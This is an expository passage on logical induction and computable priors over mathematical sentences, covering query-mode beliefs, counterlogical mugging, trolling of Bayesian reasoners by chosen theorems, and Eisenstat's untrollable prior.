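The trader $T'$ must be efficiently computable, so it needs to look up the old prices quickly. This is easy for the belief states described so far, which give a nonzero probability to only finitely many sentences. But the general definition of a market allows a day's prices to be any computable function on all sentences, so the table of old prices might be infinite.

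In that case, the result can fail. Let $\phi_n$ be "the $10^n$-th digit of π is even", and assume as before that these digits are unpredictable, so that an inductor's price for $\phi_n$ on day $n$ approaches 50 cents. Suppose we replace the day-1 prices with a list that prices every $\phi_n$ correctly, at a dollar if it is true and at zero if it is false. A program can compute any entry, given enough time. The list gives a trader answers that it could not have computed fast enough itself. The trader can look up the day-1 price of $\phi_n$, buy a share for about 50 cents if that price is a dollar, wait for the proof, and then repeat this with a later sentence. It gains about 50 cents each time and never risks more than a dollar, so it exploits the market, even though only the day-1 prices have changed.

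The argument still works for infinitely many opinions if a program can compute each altered probability in time polynomial in the length of the sentence, because $T'$ can then calculate the old prices as it needs them.

An agent that uses its beliefs from day 12, or even day one million, as a prior therefore gets no guarantee from the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does produce specific prices for day 12, but there is little reason to trust them, because they depend on at most twelve traders from an arbitrary list and cover only sentences that those traders mention.

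### Which questions an early state covers

In 2024, Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, used a simpler problem to show what this means for questions that arise late. The problem replaces all of mathematics with one infinite sequence of bits, and its only sentences have the form "bit $k$ is 1". On day $n$, a standard logical inductor would tend to have reasonable probabilities for an initial stretch of bits whose length is polynomial in $n$, and for bits at easily computed positions, such as 10, 100 and 1,000. Its other probabilities might be worthless. This describes typical behaviour informally and is not a theorem.

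The limit on traders' computing time explains this pattern. The timely-learning theorem concerns the $n$-th sentence on day $n$, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that this pairing is somewhat arbitrary. If a program can efficiently write down $\phi_n$, another can efficiently write down $\phi_{n^2}$ or $\phi_{10n^3+3}$, so the inductor eventually learns those by day $n$ too. This works for any polynomial, but a polynomial-time trader can't write down $2^n$ different sentences on day $n$. It can still name a few very distant positions, such as $10^n$, because the numeral has only $n+1$ digits.

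Suppose the list on day 100 has $100^3$ entries, or one million. There are $9 \times 10^{99}$ positions with 100 digits, so one chosen at random is almost certainly not on the list, though $10^{99}$ may well be.

For a position that isn't on the list, "bit $k$ is 1" and "bit $k$ is 0" both have the default probability of 0, although one of them must be true. This makes decisions depend on irrelevant details of the calculation. In counterlogical mugging, an agent that multiplies each payoff by the default probability of its outcome values paying at $0. If it instead calculates the probability of "even" as one minus the probability of "odd", it values paying at −$10.

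An updateless agent needs answers to far more questions than a list can hold. To choose a policy, it has to answer questions such as "if I take action $A$ in situation $h$, how does my expected utility change?" If $h$ is a record of 100 yes-or-no observations, there are $2^{100}$ possible situations, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A list of a million entries covers fewer than one in $10^{24}$ of them. Each further observation doubles the number of situations.

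The agent also can't count on ending up in one of the few situations that are easy to name in advance. Observations usually contain some noise, such as the last digit of a thermometer reading, so usually no short program would have singled out a long record of them beforehand.

### Using the limit as a fixed belief state

Using the limiting probabilities $P_\infty$ as an agent's fixed prior does not help with bets about π, even though they cover every sentence. In the limit, the correct parity of the trillionth digit has probability 1, so the agent would refuse to pay. Also, no program can compute $P_\infty$.

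Appel's earlier post, *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, argues that a trader can exploit any assignment of probabilities that stays the same every day. This includes $P_\infty$, so the limit of a logical inductor is not itself a logical inductor.

The argument uses a tree of sentences about an infinite string of bits that the axioms don't constrain. Level $m$ of the tree contains $2^m$ sentences, one for each possible setting of the first $m$ bits. Exactly one of them is true, so their prices must add up to a dollar. If they didn't, a trader could profit without limit by buying or selling the whole set every day. At least one sentence on level $m$ must therefore cost $2^{-m}$ dollars or less.

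The trader works through the tree one sentence per day. Each day it sells the shares it bought the day before and spends a dollar on the next sentence. A cap on the number of shares, which rises each day, deals with prices at or near zero. Prices never change, so the trader always gets its money back, and its net worth never falls below −$1. On level 10, the cheapest of the 1,024 sentences costs at most 1/1,024 of a dollar, so a dollar buys at least 1,024 shares. In worlds where that sentence is true, the trader's net worth that day is at least $1,023. The same purchase on level 20 makes it worth over a million dollars. The axioms don't refute any of these sentences, so such worlds always remain plausible, and the trader therefore exploits the market.

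The gains can all occur in the same world. If we start at the top of the tree and always follow the cheaper branch, the price falls by at least half at every level, and in the world with that string of bits the trader's net worth exceeds every bound. Even in that world, its net worth is −$1 on most days and jumps only when the trader happens to hold the right sentence. The trader never keeps the profit, because it sells the shares the next day for what it paid. In a real inductor, the price may have fallen by then, and repeated losses would use up the trader's budget.

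For Peano arithmetic, the post builds the tree from statements that various theories are consistent. A commenter pointed out that some of its branches are contradictory, because the consistency of a stronger theory can imply the consistency of a weaker one. Sentences that refer to their own probabilities avoid this problem.

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* suggests that the criterion may be too strong and offers two ways to weaken it. The first is to count a trader as exploiting the market only if the worlds where it gains without limit together have positive probability. The second is to require the trader's net worth to tend to infinity in some world, so that occasional jumps are not enough. The same commenter sketched an argument that a constant distribution would fail the second test too. A trader could look for a sequence of sentences in which the conjunction of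 the first $n$ has a price of at most $2^{-n}$, and spend $2^{-n}$ dollars on each conjunction. It would spend a dollar in total, and if all the sentences were true, it would own an ever-growing number of winning shares. The commenter expected the remaining details to be routine but did not give a full proof.

Abram Demski, a co-author of *Understanding Trust*, called the result "puzzling but far from damning", because logical inductors still learn to trust their later beliefs over their earlier ones. He also described unpublished work on a weaker criterion that a constant distribution can satisfy, with most of the proof done by Sam Eisenstat. As Demski recalled the theorem, any method for setting prices that satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process also satisfies the original one. A constant distribution can satisfy the weaker criterion only for the particular deductive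 process it suits, which Demski regards as foreknowledge, not induction. He gave the result from memory, said it might need further technical assumptions, and later confirmed that he had not written it up.

If the theorem holds, the constant-limit result is a weaker objection to logical induction as an account of learning. But the theorem doesn't help an updateless agent, which needs to keep using one belief state. The logical induction criterion concerns how beliefs change over time, and no fixed prior can satisfy it, so a good fixed prior must meet some other standard.

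### Beliefs that answer when asked

Appel proposes replacing the list with an algorithm. A reasoner holds its beliefs in *query mode* if its belief state is a program that takes a question and computes a probability. For the sequence of bits, this can be any program that takes a position $k$ and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The reasoner can improve the program each day, as a standard inductor extends its list. Years later, an agent can run the program from day 12 on a question that nobody had thought of on day 12.

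This makes the number of possible situations less of a problem. When the agent has made 100 observations that describe its situation, it gives them to the early program and gets an answer. The program never has to consider the other $10^{30}$ situations.

In a standard inductor, a trader's order for one sentence may depend on the price of any other, so the algorithm has to find all of a day's prices together. A market that sorts sentences into levels can answer questions separately.

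Garrabrant and colleagues wrote beliefs out as a list because an explicit list separates what a reasoner already knows from what it could work out with more computing. For example, most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but for a much longer sum of ones they have to count. Query mode blurs this distinction. If the program from day 12 can run without a time limit, it can compute the trillionth digit of π when someone asks. Its answer would then depend on how much computing the later agent could do, and the agent would refuse Omega just as if it had updated.

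### How long the early program may run

The program needs at least enough time to read the question, and longer questions take longer to read. Appel therefore proposes an allowance that is linear in the length of the question, so a question twice as long gets twice as much time. The table below uses two allowances, with rates chosen only as examples. One gives a second per digit of the numeral, and the other gives n microseconds for position n.

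| Digit of π | Digits in the numeral | One second per digit of the numeral | One microsecond per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| third | 1 | 1 second | 3 microseconds |
| millionth | 7 | 7 seconds | 1 second |
| trillionth | 13 | 13 seconds | 12 days |
| quadrillionth | 16 | 16 seconds | 32 years |

A fast computer can find the trillionth digit within twelve days, so the allowance in the last column would bring later knowledge into the early belief state. The linear allowance gives a question about the quadrillionth digit only three seconds more than one about the trillionth.

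Appel argues that an even stricter limit would be unfair, because it could leave the early reasoner without enough time to understand the question. He compares the early reasoner to a person whose far more capable future self refers a decision back to them. If the person needs a day to understand the situation, a week to think about it seems reasonable, while ten seconds would be too short and a hundred years would defeat the purpose.

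The limit also matters when agents try to cooperate. Suppose a small agent will cooperate with a much more powerful one only if it can see that the powerful agent will use quick, simple reasoning to decide not to betray it. If the powerful agent simulates the small one in full, it will find that the small agent will defect, and it might as well defect too. It could have gained the small agent's cooperation by relying on its early, simple beliefs. As in counterlogical mugging, an agent with unlimited thinking time can do worse than a simpler one.

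**Distant digits of π.** With 13 seconds to think, the early program can't compute the trillionth digit. If it gives each parity a probability of 50%, the agent pays. The program can compute the third digit in that time, so the agent refuses. The dividing line between these cases depends on the early reasoner's speed. An ordinary computer can find the millionth digit in about a second, so an agent with that much computing power would also refuse for that digit, while someone working by hand might pay. However fast the early reasoner is, it can't compute digits far enough along in time, unless there is a method vastly faster than any now known.

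One commenter objected that the amount of computation is irrelevant, and that the agent should ask whether Omega really hadn't computed the digit beforehand and would have paid. These doubts should affect the early probabilities. If Omega may have chosen the trillionth digit because it is even, the early probability of the reward should be lower. But even an agent that trusts Omega completely has to decide which of its beliefs about the digit to use, which is the question the time limit addresses.

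Suppose every even-numbered bit is 0 and every odd-numbered bit is 1, and Omega asks for money because bit 206,892,346 is 0. The early program can compute this bit from the last digit of its position, so it assigns zero probability to the case where Omega would have rewarded the agent, and the agent refuses to pay. Appel says of this case, "I might be updateless, but I'm not *that* updateless." An early list might not contain this position, whereas a program of a few lines gives the right answer for every position.

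**Positions written in unary.** Appel imagines a sequence in which every bit is 0, except possibly at positions whose decimal numeral consists entirely of ones. Such a numeral can be read in unary, where a number is written as that many ones, so 11111 means five. If the numeral has $k$ ones, the bit at that position is 0 if the $k$-th digit of π is even and 1 if it is odd. For example, 1,111,111,111 has ten ones, and the tenth digit of π is 3, so the bit at that position is 1.

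A question about the $k$-th digit is now at least $k$ symbols long, so the allowance is proportional to $k$. By the time Omega has finished reading out the position, the agent has had roughly enough time to compute the digit, so it keeps its money. (The best-known methods need slightly more than $k$ steps, but a question padded to $k^2$ symbols would leave plenty of time.) Appel sees this as useful because padding lets a program with a linear allowance imitate one with a quadratic allowance.

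The early probability therefore also depends on the question's wording. If the early program gets one second per symbol, it has 13 seconds to find the trillionth digit when the digit's position is written in decimal, and about 32,000 years when it is written in unary. It may answer 50% in the decimal case and give the correct parity with certainty in the unary case, although the two sentences are provably equivalent. An agent using these beliefs would then pay Omega in the decimal case and refuse in the unary case, so Omega could get the money by writing the position in decimal.

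The time limit doesn't make the answers accurate. A program that answers 50% to every question runs within the limit. If it replaced an inductor's day-12 beliefs, the market would still be a logical inductor, because the program runs in polynomial time and the finite-change argument would still apply.

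## How true theorems can push a Bayesian prior anywhere

A program that answers 50% to every question can't learn anything from a proof. The most direct remedy is a reasoner that starts with one computable prior over all mathematical sentences and conditions on each proved theorem as it would on an observation. This reasoner assigns a probability to every late sentence from the start. An updateless agent could also return to the prior, or to the prior conditioned on an early batch of theorems, which it can't do with a logical inductor's prices.

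In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn reports what researchers at a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted from such a prior. A program should be able to compute the prior and quickly approximate the effect of a new axiom. As the reasoner considers more sentences, its probabilities should approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which it considers them. A sentence of $\ell$ symbols should have a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}$ unless logic rules it out. A reasoner who learns that 90% of a long list of sentences are true should give each one a probability of about 90%, unless logic demands otherwise.

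Coin flips give a very simple computable prior. Here, a sentence is atomic if it isn't built from shorter sentences with "and", "or", "not" or "implies". A fair coin flip decides whether each atomic sentence is true, and truth tables decide the rest. This prior respects propositional logic, the rules for those four connectives, but contains no arithmetic. It gives probability 1/2 to "the trillionth digit of π is odd", and also to "x + 0 = x for every number x". Conditioning on theorems is meant to supply the rest of mathematics.

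### Pushing a probability down and up

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski showed that someone who chooses which theorems to show a Bayesian reasoner can make it believe or disbelieve almost any unsettled sentence, without showing it anything false. Demski calls this trolling.

Let $A$ be "the trillionth digit of π is odd", the case where Omega would pay the reward, and let $B$ be "x + 0 = x for every number x". $B$ is an axiom of arithmetic, so "$A$ implies $B$" is a theorem. The coin-flip prior initially gives each of the four combinations of $A$ and $B$ probability 1/4. The theorem rules out only the combination where $A$ is true and $B$ is false. $A$ is true in one of the three that remain, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

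The reasoner has learned that $A$ has a consequence it was unsure of, which counts against $A$, but it has learned nothing about π. Demski compares this update to losing confidence in the axiom of choice after learning that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is cut into pieces that are reassembled as two balls of the original size. Unlike the paradox, which is hard to believe, $B$ is obviously true to anyone who knows arithmetic.

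A troll can repeat the trick with a new atomic theorem in place of $B$ each time. Each repetition halves the odds of $A$, $P(A)/P(\text{not } A)$. The last column of the table gives the value of paying in counterlogical mugging, using the earlier formula $110p - 10$.

| Theorems shown | Odds of $A$ | Probability of $A$ | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 1/2 | $45.00 |
| 1 | 1 : 2 | 1/3 | $26.67 |
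| 2 | 1 : 4 | 1/5 | $12.00 |
| 3 | 1 : 8 | 1/9 | $2.22 |
| 4 | 1 : 16 | 1/17 | −$3.53 |
| 10 | 1 : 1,024 | 1/1,025 | −$9.89 |

An agent that takes its early beliefs from just before the first theorem pays Omega, but one that takes them from just after the fourth refuses, even though all four theorems are unrelated to the digit.

To push the probability up, the troll uses theorems of the form "if $A$ is false, then $B$", again with a new $B$ each time. Each theorem halves the odds against $A$. After the ten steps in the table, twenty of these theorems bring the odds to 1,024 : 1 in favour of $A$. If the troll keeps reversing direction with larger and larger swings, the probability never settles.

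The effect of "$A$ implies $B$" disappears once the reasoner learns $B$. In the coin-flip prior, learning the ten theorems used as $B$ would return the probability of $A$ to 1/2. More generally, conditioning on a fixed finite set of theorems gives the same probabilities in any order. The troll succeeds because it chooses which theorems the reasoner learns early and always has more theorems to hold back.

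### Why every computable prior has this weakness

The coin-flip prior is crude, but a better one doesn't escape. Demski credits the following proof mainly to Garrabrant. It applies to any computable prior $P$ that respects propositional logic and gives no theorem probability zero. Let $A$ be any sentence with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose that $B$ is a theorem with $P(B \mid A) \le 1/2$. After the reasoner conditions on "$A$ implies $B$", the odds of $A$ are

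$$\frac{P(A \wedge (A \to B))}{P(\neg A \wedge (A \to B))} = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(\neg A)} = P(B \mid A)\,\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \le \frac12 \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}.$$

The denominator simplifies because a false $A$ implies everything, so the theorem rules out none of the cases where $A$ is false.

It remains to show that a suitable $B$ always exists. Suppose instead that $P(B \mid A)$ were above 1/2 for every theorem $B$. If arithmetic refutes a sentence $C$, then "not $C$" is a theorem, so $P(C \mid A)$ is below 1/2. A program could then compute any sentence's probability given $A$ and output "yes" if it is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It would output "yes" for every provable sentence and "no" for every refutable one.

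No program can answer "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may give either answer when a sentence is neither. Logicians call the provable and the refutable sentences *recursively inseparable*. To see why, suppose that such a program $S$ exists and always gives an answer. We can then write a second program $E$ that runs $S$ on the sentence "$E$ outputs 0", and outputs 1 if $S$ answers "yes" and 0 if $S$ answers "no". (A program can refer to its own code.) If $S$ answers "yes", arithmetic can refute the sentence by following the run of $E$ step by step, so $S$ should have answered "no". If $S$ answers "no", arithmetic can prove the sentence in the same way, so $S$ should have answered "yes".

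This argument assumes that the program computes $P$ exactly. If it can only approximate each probability, though to any desired accuracy, the same reasoning gives a theorem $B$ with $P(B \mid A) \le 0.51$, which is almost as good for the troll.

Conditioning on the new theorem produces another computable prior that respects propositional logic, so the troll can find another $B$ and continue. The troll can keep moving the probability of $A$ back and forth forever only if that probability stays strictly between 0 and 1. This holds for an undecidable $A$ (one that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes) if the prior gives a positive probability to every sentence consistent with arithmetic. Trolling can also do harm when $A$ is provable, because the reasoner may be almost certain that $A$ is false until it sees the proof.

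A prior that already gave probability 1 to every theorem would leave the troll nothing to reveal. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no computable prior can do this while obeying the laws of probability. Some priors that give every theorem probability 1 are computable in the limit, meaning that for each probability, a program can produce guesses that converge to it. However, nobody can tell how close any guess is, so Mercier and colleagues consider such priors useless in practice. They leave open how to define a computable prior that learns logically. As a starting point, they suggest requiring only that someone who has learned $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$" be certain of $B$. Every prior in Garrabrant's argument satisfies this requirement, so the requirement doesn't prevent trolling.

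### Conditioning on the existence of a proof

Demski's main theorem concerns a reasoner that conditions on "$t$ is provable" instead of on $t$ itself. He wanted the reasoner to respond to proofs in a way its earlier self would endorse, so that it would have no reason to rewrite itself. He set aside cases like counterlogical mugging, where an agent may want to ignore a proof. The reasoner's prior obeys the provability logic GLS, which includes the rule that whatever is provable is true. A program can decide what follows in GLS, so a computable prior can respect all of it.

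This reasoner is still vulnerable. The troll now aims at the statement "arithmetic does not refute $A$". If this statement is true, arithmetic can't prove both "$A$ implies $B$" and "$A$ implies not $B$", because together they would refute $A$. Given that $A$ is not refutable, the probabilities that these two sentences are provable therefore sum to at most 1. Suppose "$A$ implies $B$ is provable" had a conditional probability above 1/2 for every theorem $B$. It would then be below 1/2 for every refutable $B$, and a program could again separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. So there is some theorem $B$ for which it is at most 1/2. (Demski's published proof takes another route and reverses an inequality on the way, but the theorem holds.)

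The troll shows the reasoner that "$A$ implies $B$" is provable. This eliminates at least half of the probability that arithmetic does not refute $A$, but none of the probability that it does, because a refutable sentence provably implies everything. By repeating this, the troll drives the probability that $A$ is not refutable towards zero. The probability of $A$ must also fall towards zero, because in this reasoner's logic a true sentence is never refutable.

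Unlike in the simpler case, the troll can push $A$ down only if the reasoner thinks that arithmetic might refute $A$, and up only if it thinks that arithmetic might prove $A$. The method therefore fails if the reasoner is already certain that $A$ is undecidable. But Demski shows that for some undecidable sentences the reasoner can never rule out either a proof or a refutation. Otherwise a program could wait for it to rule one out for each sentence, and so separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do. Inserting extra theorems into any sequence can thus make the probabilities of some sentences swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1.

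In June 2016, Demski questioned whether GLS was the right requirement. GLS ensures that the reasoner accepts $t$ given that $t$ is provable. An agent making plans instead needs to accept $t$ given that its future self *has* a proof of $t$. A prior that satisfies GLS can still assign some probability to a future where the agent appears to have a proof but $t$ isn't provable. To avoid this, the agent would need a special link between its own theorem prover and the statement that $t$ is provable, and this link wouldn't automatically cover other theorem provers it encounters.

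He also concluded that an earlier self can endorse the later self's plans without endorsing a Bayesian update on proofs. It is enough that the earlier self would adopt the later self's probabilities if it knew what they were:

$$P(\phi \mid \text{the later probability of } \phi \text{ is } p) = p.$$

The need for an earlier self's approval amounts to Bayesian conditioning only if the earlier self knows exactly how the later self will respond to each piece of evidence. A reasoner that is uncertain about mathematics usually doesn't know this, because its later self may do calculations it can't foresee. The self-trust theorem for logical inductors establishes a weaker condition of the same general kind. The need for approval is therefore a weaker argument for conditioning on theorems than Demski first thought.

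### Why predicting the troll does not help

Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the reasoner goes wrong by ignoring where its information comes from. Suppose a person picks only red balls from a pit to show you. You can infer little about the colours in the pit from a long run of red balls. A reasoner that expects a troll to show it theorems unfavourable to $A$ might similarly learn to discount them.

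Accurate prediction does make each theorem less surprising. The odds of $A$ fall by the factor $P(B \mid A)$, which is close to 1 if the reasoner was already nearly sure of $B$. But many small reductions can add up. Suppose that, given $A$ and everything shown so far, the reasoner gives probability 1/2 to the first $B$, 2/3 to the next, then 3/4, and so on. By the 99th theorem it is predicting with 99% confidence, yet the odds of $A$ have fallen to

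$$\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 \cdots \frac{99}{100} = \frac{1}{100}$$

of their original value, and they will keep falling towards zero.

Demski sketched an argument that no computable prior can predict well enough to avoid this. He gave it for the reasoner that conditions on provability, but it also works for one that conditions on theorems directly. Consider a troll that goes through all the theorems $B_1, B_2, \dots$ in a fixed order and shows the reasoner "$A$ implies $B_n$" for each. After $n$ steps, the odds of $A$ are

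$$\frac{P(A \wedge B_1 \wedge \dots \wedge B_n)}{P(\neg A)}.$$

Suppose the numerator falls toward a positive limit $c$ but never below it. After enough steps it is less than $2c$. From then on, every theorem has a probability above 1/2 given $A, B_1, \dots, B_n$, because adding any further theorem keeps the numerator at or above $c$. Every refutable sentence then has a probability below 1/2, so a program could use these probabilities to separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Since that is impossible, the numerator must fall to zero, and the probability of $A$ falls with it.

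This troll doesn't search for especially damaging theorems, and the same list works against every such prior. Even if the reasoner has far more computing power than the troll and knows which theorem comes next, it can't avoid the fall unless its prior isn't computable, doesn't respect logic, or doesn't become confident enough in the patterns it predicts. Demski had no good way to model a reasoner that accounts for how the troll selects its theorems, but this result makes that approach much less appealing.

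The reasoner can protect itself by proving each $B_n$ before the troll shows it "$A$ implies $B_n$", because the troll's theorem then adds nothing. This requires it to find theorems in an order that doesn't depend on what it expects the troll to do next. But Demski's main concern was that the reasoner's own theorem prover might find theorems in an equally misleading order without any troll.

Some orders are harmless. A commenter on Demski's post asked what would happen if a proof of "not $A$ implies $B$" always followed a proof of "$A$ implies $B$". The two theorems together imply $B$, so in the coin-flip prior the probability of $A$ would fall to 1/3 and return to 1/2 each time, which looks acceptable. The commenter also asked which conditions on a theorem prover would guarantee such a limited range, but the post doesn't give any. Other ways of learning avoid the problem for every order.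 *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior, later found by Sam Eisenstat, that makes trolling impossible when used with a modified form of conditioning. A logical inductor's prices also converge, though *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that an inductor isn't exactly a Bayesian probability distribution.

### Learning general laws from examples

Even if a reasoner's probabilities settle, they may not settle on the truth. Someone who checks more and more even numbers, and finds that each is the sum of two primes, might reasonably become more and more confident that this holds for all even numbers above 2. Haim Gaifman proposed a strong form of this idea in 1964. His condition, often called *Gaifman inductivity*, requires that

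$$P(\text{for every } x,\ \phi(x)) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P(\phi(0) \wedge \phi(1) \wedge \dots \wedge \phi(n)).$$

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) applies the same idea to functions. There, the probability that two functions are equal is the greatest lower bound of the probabilities that they agree on finite lists of arguments.

Gaifman's condition requires more than the laws of probability do. The axioms of arithmetic allow worlds with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, where a general law can hold for all the ordinary numbers but fail for an extra one. The condition requires such failures to have probability zero.

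Gaifman's condition is far too strong for arithmetic. Mercier and colleagues consider any prior that gives every theorem of Peano arithmetic probability 1 and, when two sentences provably exclude each other, makes the probability that one of them is true the sum of their probabilities. They prove that if such a prior also satisfies Gaifman's condition, it gives every true sentence probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The proof starts with claims that a finite calculation can settle, which are provable or refutable. If a general law about such claims is true, every finite list of its instances has probability 1, so by Gaifman's condition the law does too. Repeating this step extends the result to sentences with any number of layers of "for every" and "there exists". No program can compute such a prior, even in the limit, because by Tarski's theorem no formula of arithmetic can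 define arithmetical truth.

A more modest goal is to become certain only of the simplest true general laws. A *Π1 sentence* has the form "for every $n$, $R(n)$", where a program can check $R(n)$ for any given $n$. The claim about sums of two primes is an example, and a single counterexample would refute it. A *Π2 sentence* has the form "for every $m$ there is an $n$ such that $R(m,n)$", where $R$ is again checkable. For example, the twin prime conjecture is that for every $m$ there is a pair of primes larger than $m$ that differ by two. A direct search can't refute this, because there may always be another pair beyond the numbers searched so far.

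In 2013, Will Sawin and Demski found that certainty about true Π1 sentences has a cost. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), it forces a reasoner with "some plausible coherence properties" to give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences. The following three conditions are enough to prove this:

1. For every sentence $\phi$, a program produces guesses $P_1(\phi), P_2(\phi), \dots$ that converge to a limit $P(\phi)$.
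2. If $\phi$ is a true Π1 sentence, then $P(\phi) = 1$.
3. If $P(\phi) = 1$ and arithmetic proves that $\phi$ and $\theta$ can't both be true, then $P(\theta) = 0$.

Fix a small $\varepsilon > 0$, and let $\psi$ be the sentence "for every day $m$ there is a later day $n$ with $P_n(\psi) < \varepsilon$". This is a Π2 sentence about the reasoner's own guesses. If it were false, there would be a day $m$ after which the guess for $\psi$ never fell below $\varepsilon$. That statement about $m$ would be a true Π1 sentence, so it would have probability 1. Since it contradicts $\psi$, $P(\psi)$ would be 0, and the guesses would eventually fall below $\varepsilon$, which is a contradiction. So $\psi$ is true, which means the guesses fall below $\varepsilon$ infinitely often and their limit is at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1/1000$, the reasoner ends up at least 99.9% certain that a true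 sentence is false.

These conditions require very little coherence. If we also require that $P(\text{not } \phi) = 1 - P(\phi)$, as the laws of probability do, no reasoner can satisfy them all. To see this, define a sentence's settling day as the first day whose guess is within 1/8 of every later guess, and let $\sigma$ be "on my settling day, my probability is below 1/2". Once we know $\sigma$'s settling day, we can prove or refute $\sigma$ using a finite calculation and the true Π1 sentence that the guess never again moves more than 1/8 from its value that day. If we prove $\sigma$, $P(\sigma)$ must be 1, but the guess was below 1/2 on the settling day and can't later rise above 5/8. If we refute it, $P(\sigma)$ must be 0, but the guess was at least 1/2 that day and can't later fall below 3/8.

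This is why a logical inductor can't become certain of every true general law. Any Bayesian prior that avoids trolling and converges to coherent probabilities has the same limitation.

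## A Bayesian prior whose probabilities settle

Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that lets a reasoner condition on theorems in any order without its probabilities swinging forever. Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* in 2018. The reasoner still makes ordinary Bayesian updates, but it treats the theorems as a sequence and conditions on which theorem appeared at each step.

### Drawing sentences from a fixed distribution

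The prior starts from a distribution $\mu$ that gives every sentence a positive weight. The reasoner imagines an endless sequence of sentences $S_1, S_2, \dots$ drawn from $\mu$, where any draw that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic is replaced by a new draw. The prior probability of $\phi$ is the probability that $\phi$ appears anywhere in the sequence. When a proof of $\phi$ arrives at step $n$, the reasoner conditions on "$S_n = \phi$" and moves on to step $n+1$.

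Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) had already defined a prior that draws sentences in the same way but discards any that contradict earlier ones in first-order logic, which adds "for every" and "there exists" to propositional logic. No program can detect every consistent set of first-order sentences, so a program can approximate Demski's prior only in the limit, and it can't compute how close the approximation is. Eisenstat's version needs only truth tables to check for contradictions. His new idea was to treat the sequence as the list of theorems that the reasoner will see.

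A program can compute Eisenstat's probabilities to any accuracy in a time known beforehand. Until the sequence settles $\phi$, each draw settles it with probability at least $\mu(\phi) + \mu(\neg\phi)$. If these weights add up to 1/100, the chance that $\phi$ is still unsettled after 1,000 draws is at most about 1 in 23,000.

### Where the trolling proof fails

The trolling proof assumes that the reasoner conditions on the theorem "$A$ implies $B$" itself. Eisenstat's prior meets the proof's other conditions, so a troll could still push its probabilities anywhere if the reasoner conditioned only on "$A$ implies $B$" appearing somewhere in the sequence.

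In the proof, learning "$A$ implies $B$" rules out none of the cases where $A$ is false. But nature need not draw "$A$ implies $B$" at step $n$ just because $A$ is false. Conditioning on "$S_n$ is '$A$ implies $B$'" therefore eliminates most of the cases where $A$ is false as well as most of those where it is true, so the troll can no longer count on halving the odds of $A$.

Suppose that the theorems so far settle neither $A$ nor "not $A$". Nature could draw either one next. The chance of drawing $A$ is $\mu(A)$ divided by the total weight of the sentences still allowed, which is at most 1, so the chance is at least $\mu(A)$. The same holds for "not $A$", and therefore

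$$\mu(A) \;\le\; P(A \mid S_1, \dots, S_n) \;\le\; 1 - \mu(\neg A).$$

This is a complete proof, and it holds for any order of theorems, including one that a troll has chosen.

### An example with four sentences

Let $A$ again be "the trillionth digit of π is odd" and $B$ be "x + 0 = x for every number x". For simplicity, let $\mu$ give weight 1/4 to each of the four sentences in the table and none to any others. $A$ contradicts "not $A$", and $A$, "$A$ implies $B$" and "not $B$" can't all be true.

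| First sentence | Probability of $A$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 |
| not $A$ | 0 |
| $A$ implies $B$ | 1/3 |
| not $B$ | 1/3 |

After "$A$ implies $B$", the next new sentence is equally likely to be $A$, "not $A$" or "not $B$". The last two make $A$ false, so the probability of $A$ is 1/3. The last row works the same way. The prior probability of $A$ is the average of the four rows, 5/12, so a proof of "$A$ implies $B$" lowers it only slightly.

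Suppose the troll has ten theorems, $B_1$ to $B_{10}$. $A$ and "not $A$" keep their weights of 1/4, while each "$A$ implies $B_i$" and each "not $B_i$" gets 1/40. After the troll has shown all ten implications, the only draws that matter are $A$ (1/4), "not $A$" (1/4) and the ten sentences "not $B_i$" (1/4 in total). The probability of $A$ is again 1/3. A million theorems would give the same result, because their sentences would share the same total weight.

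If the reasoner instead conditioned only on the ten implications appearing somewhere, the odds of $A$ would fall by a factor of 1,024, as with the coin-flip prior. When $A$ is true, for each $i$ either "$A$ implies $B_i$" or "not $B_i$" appears, with equal probability, so all ten implications appear with probability 1/1,024. When $A$ is false, they all appear eventually. An agent using the resulting probability would refuse to pay in counterlogical mugging, whereas it pays at 1/3.

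### Why the probabilities converge

The bounds alone would allow a probability to keep moving between them forever. Demski's post gives an argument that this doesn't happen. The version below uses a commenter's more precise form of one step.

If the theorems eventually settle a sentence $\psi$, its probability becomes 0 or 1 and stays there. Otherwise, given a margin $\varepsilon$, let $\Phi$ be a finite set of sentences that includes $\psi$ and "not $\psi$" and is large enough that the sentences outside it have a combined weight below $\mu(\psi)\,\varepsilon/2$. While $\psi$ is unsettled, nature is far more likely to draw $\psi$ than anything outside $\Phi$, so the chance that an outside sentence comes up before $\psi$ is settled is less than $\varepsilon/2$, whatever theorems have come before.

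The probability of $\psi$ therefore depends almost entirely on draws from $\Phi$. Past theorems affect these draws only by ruling out combinations of truth values for the sentences in $\Phi$. There are finitely many combinations, so after some day the theorems rule out no more of them. From then on, the probability of $\psi$ can't change by more than $\varepsilon$. This holds for every $\varepsilon$, so the probability converges.

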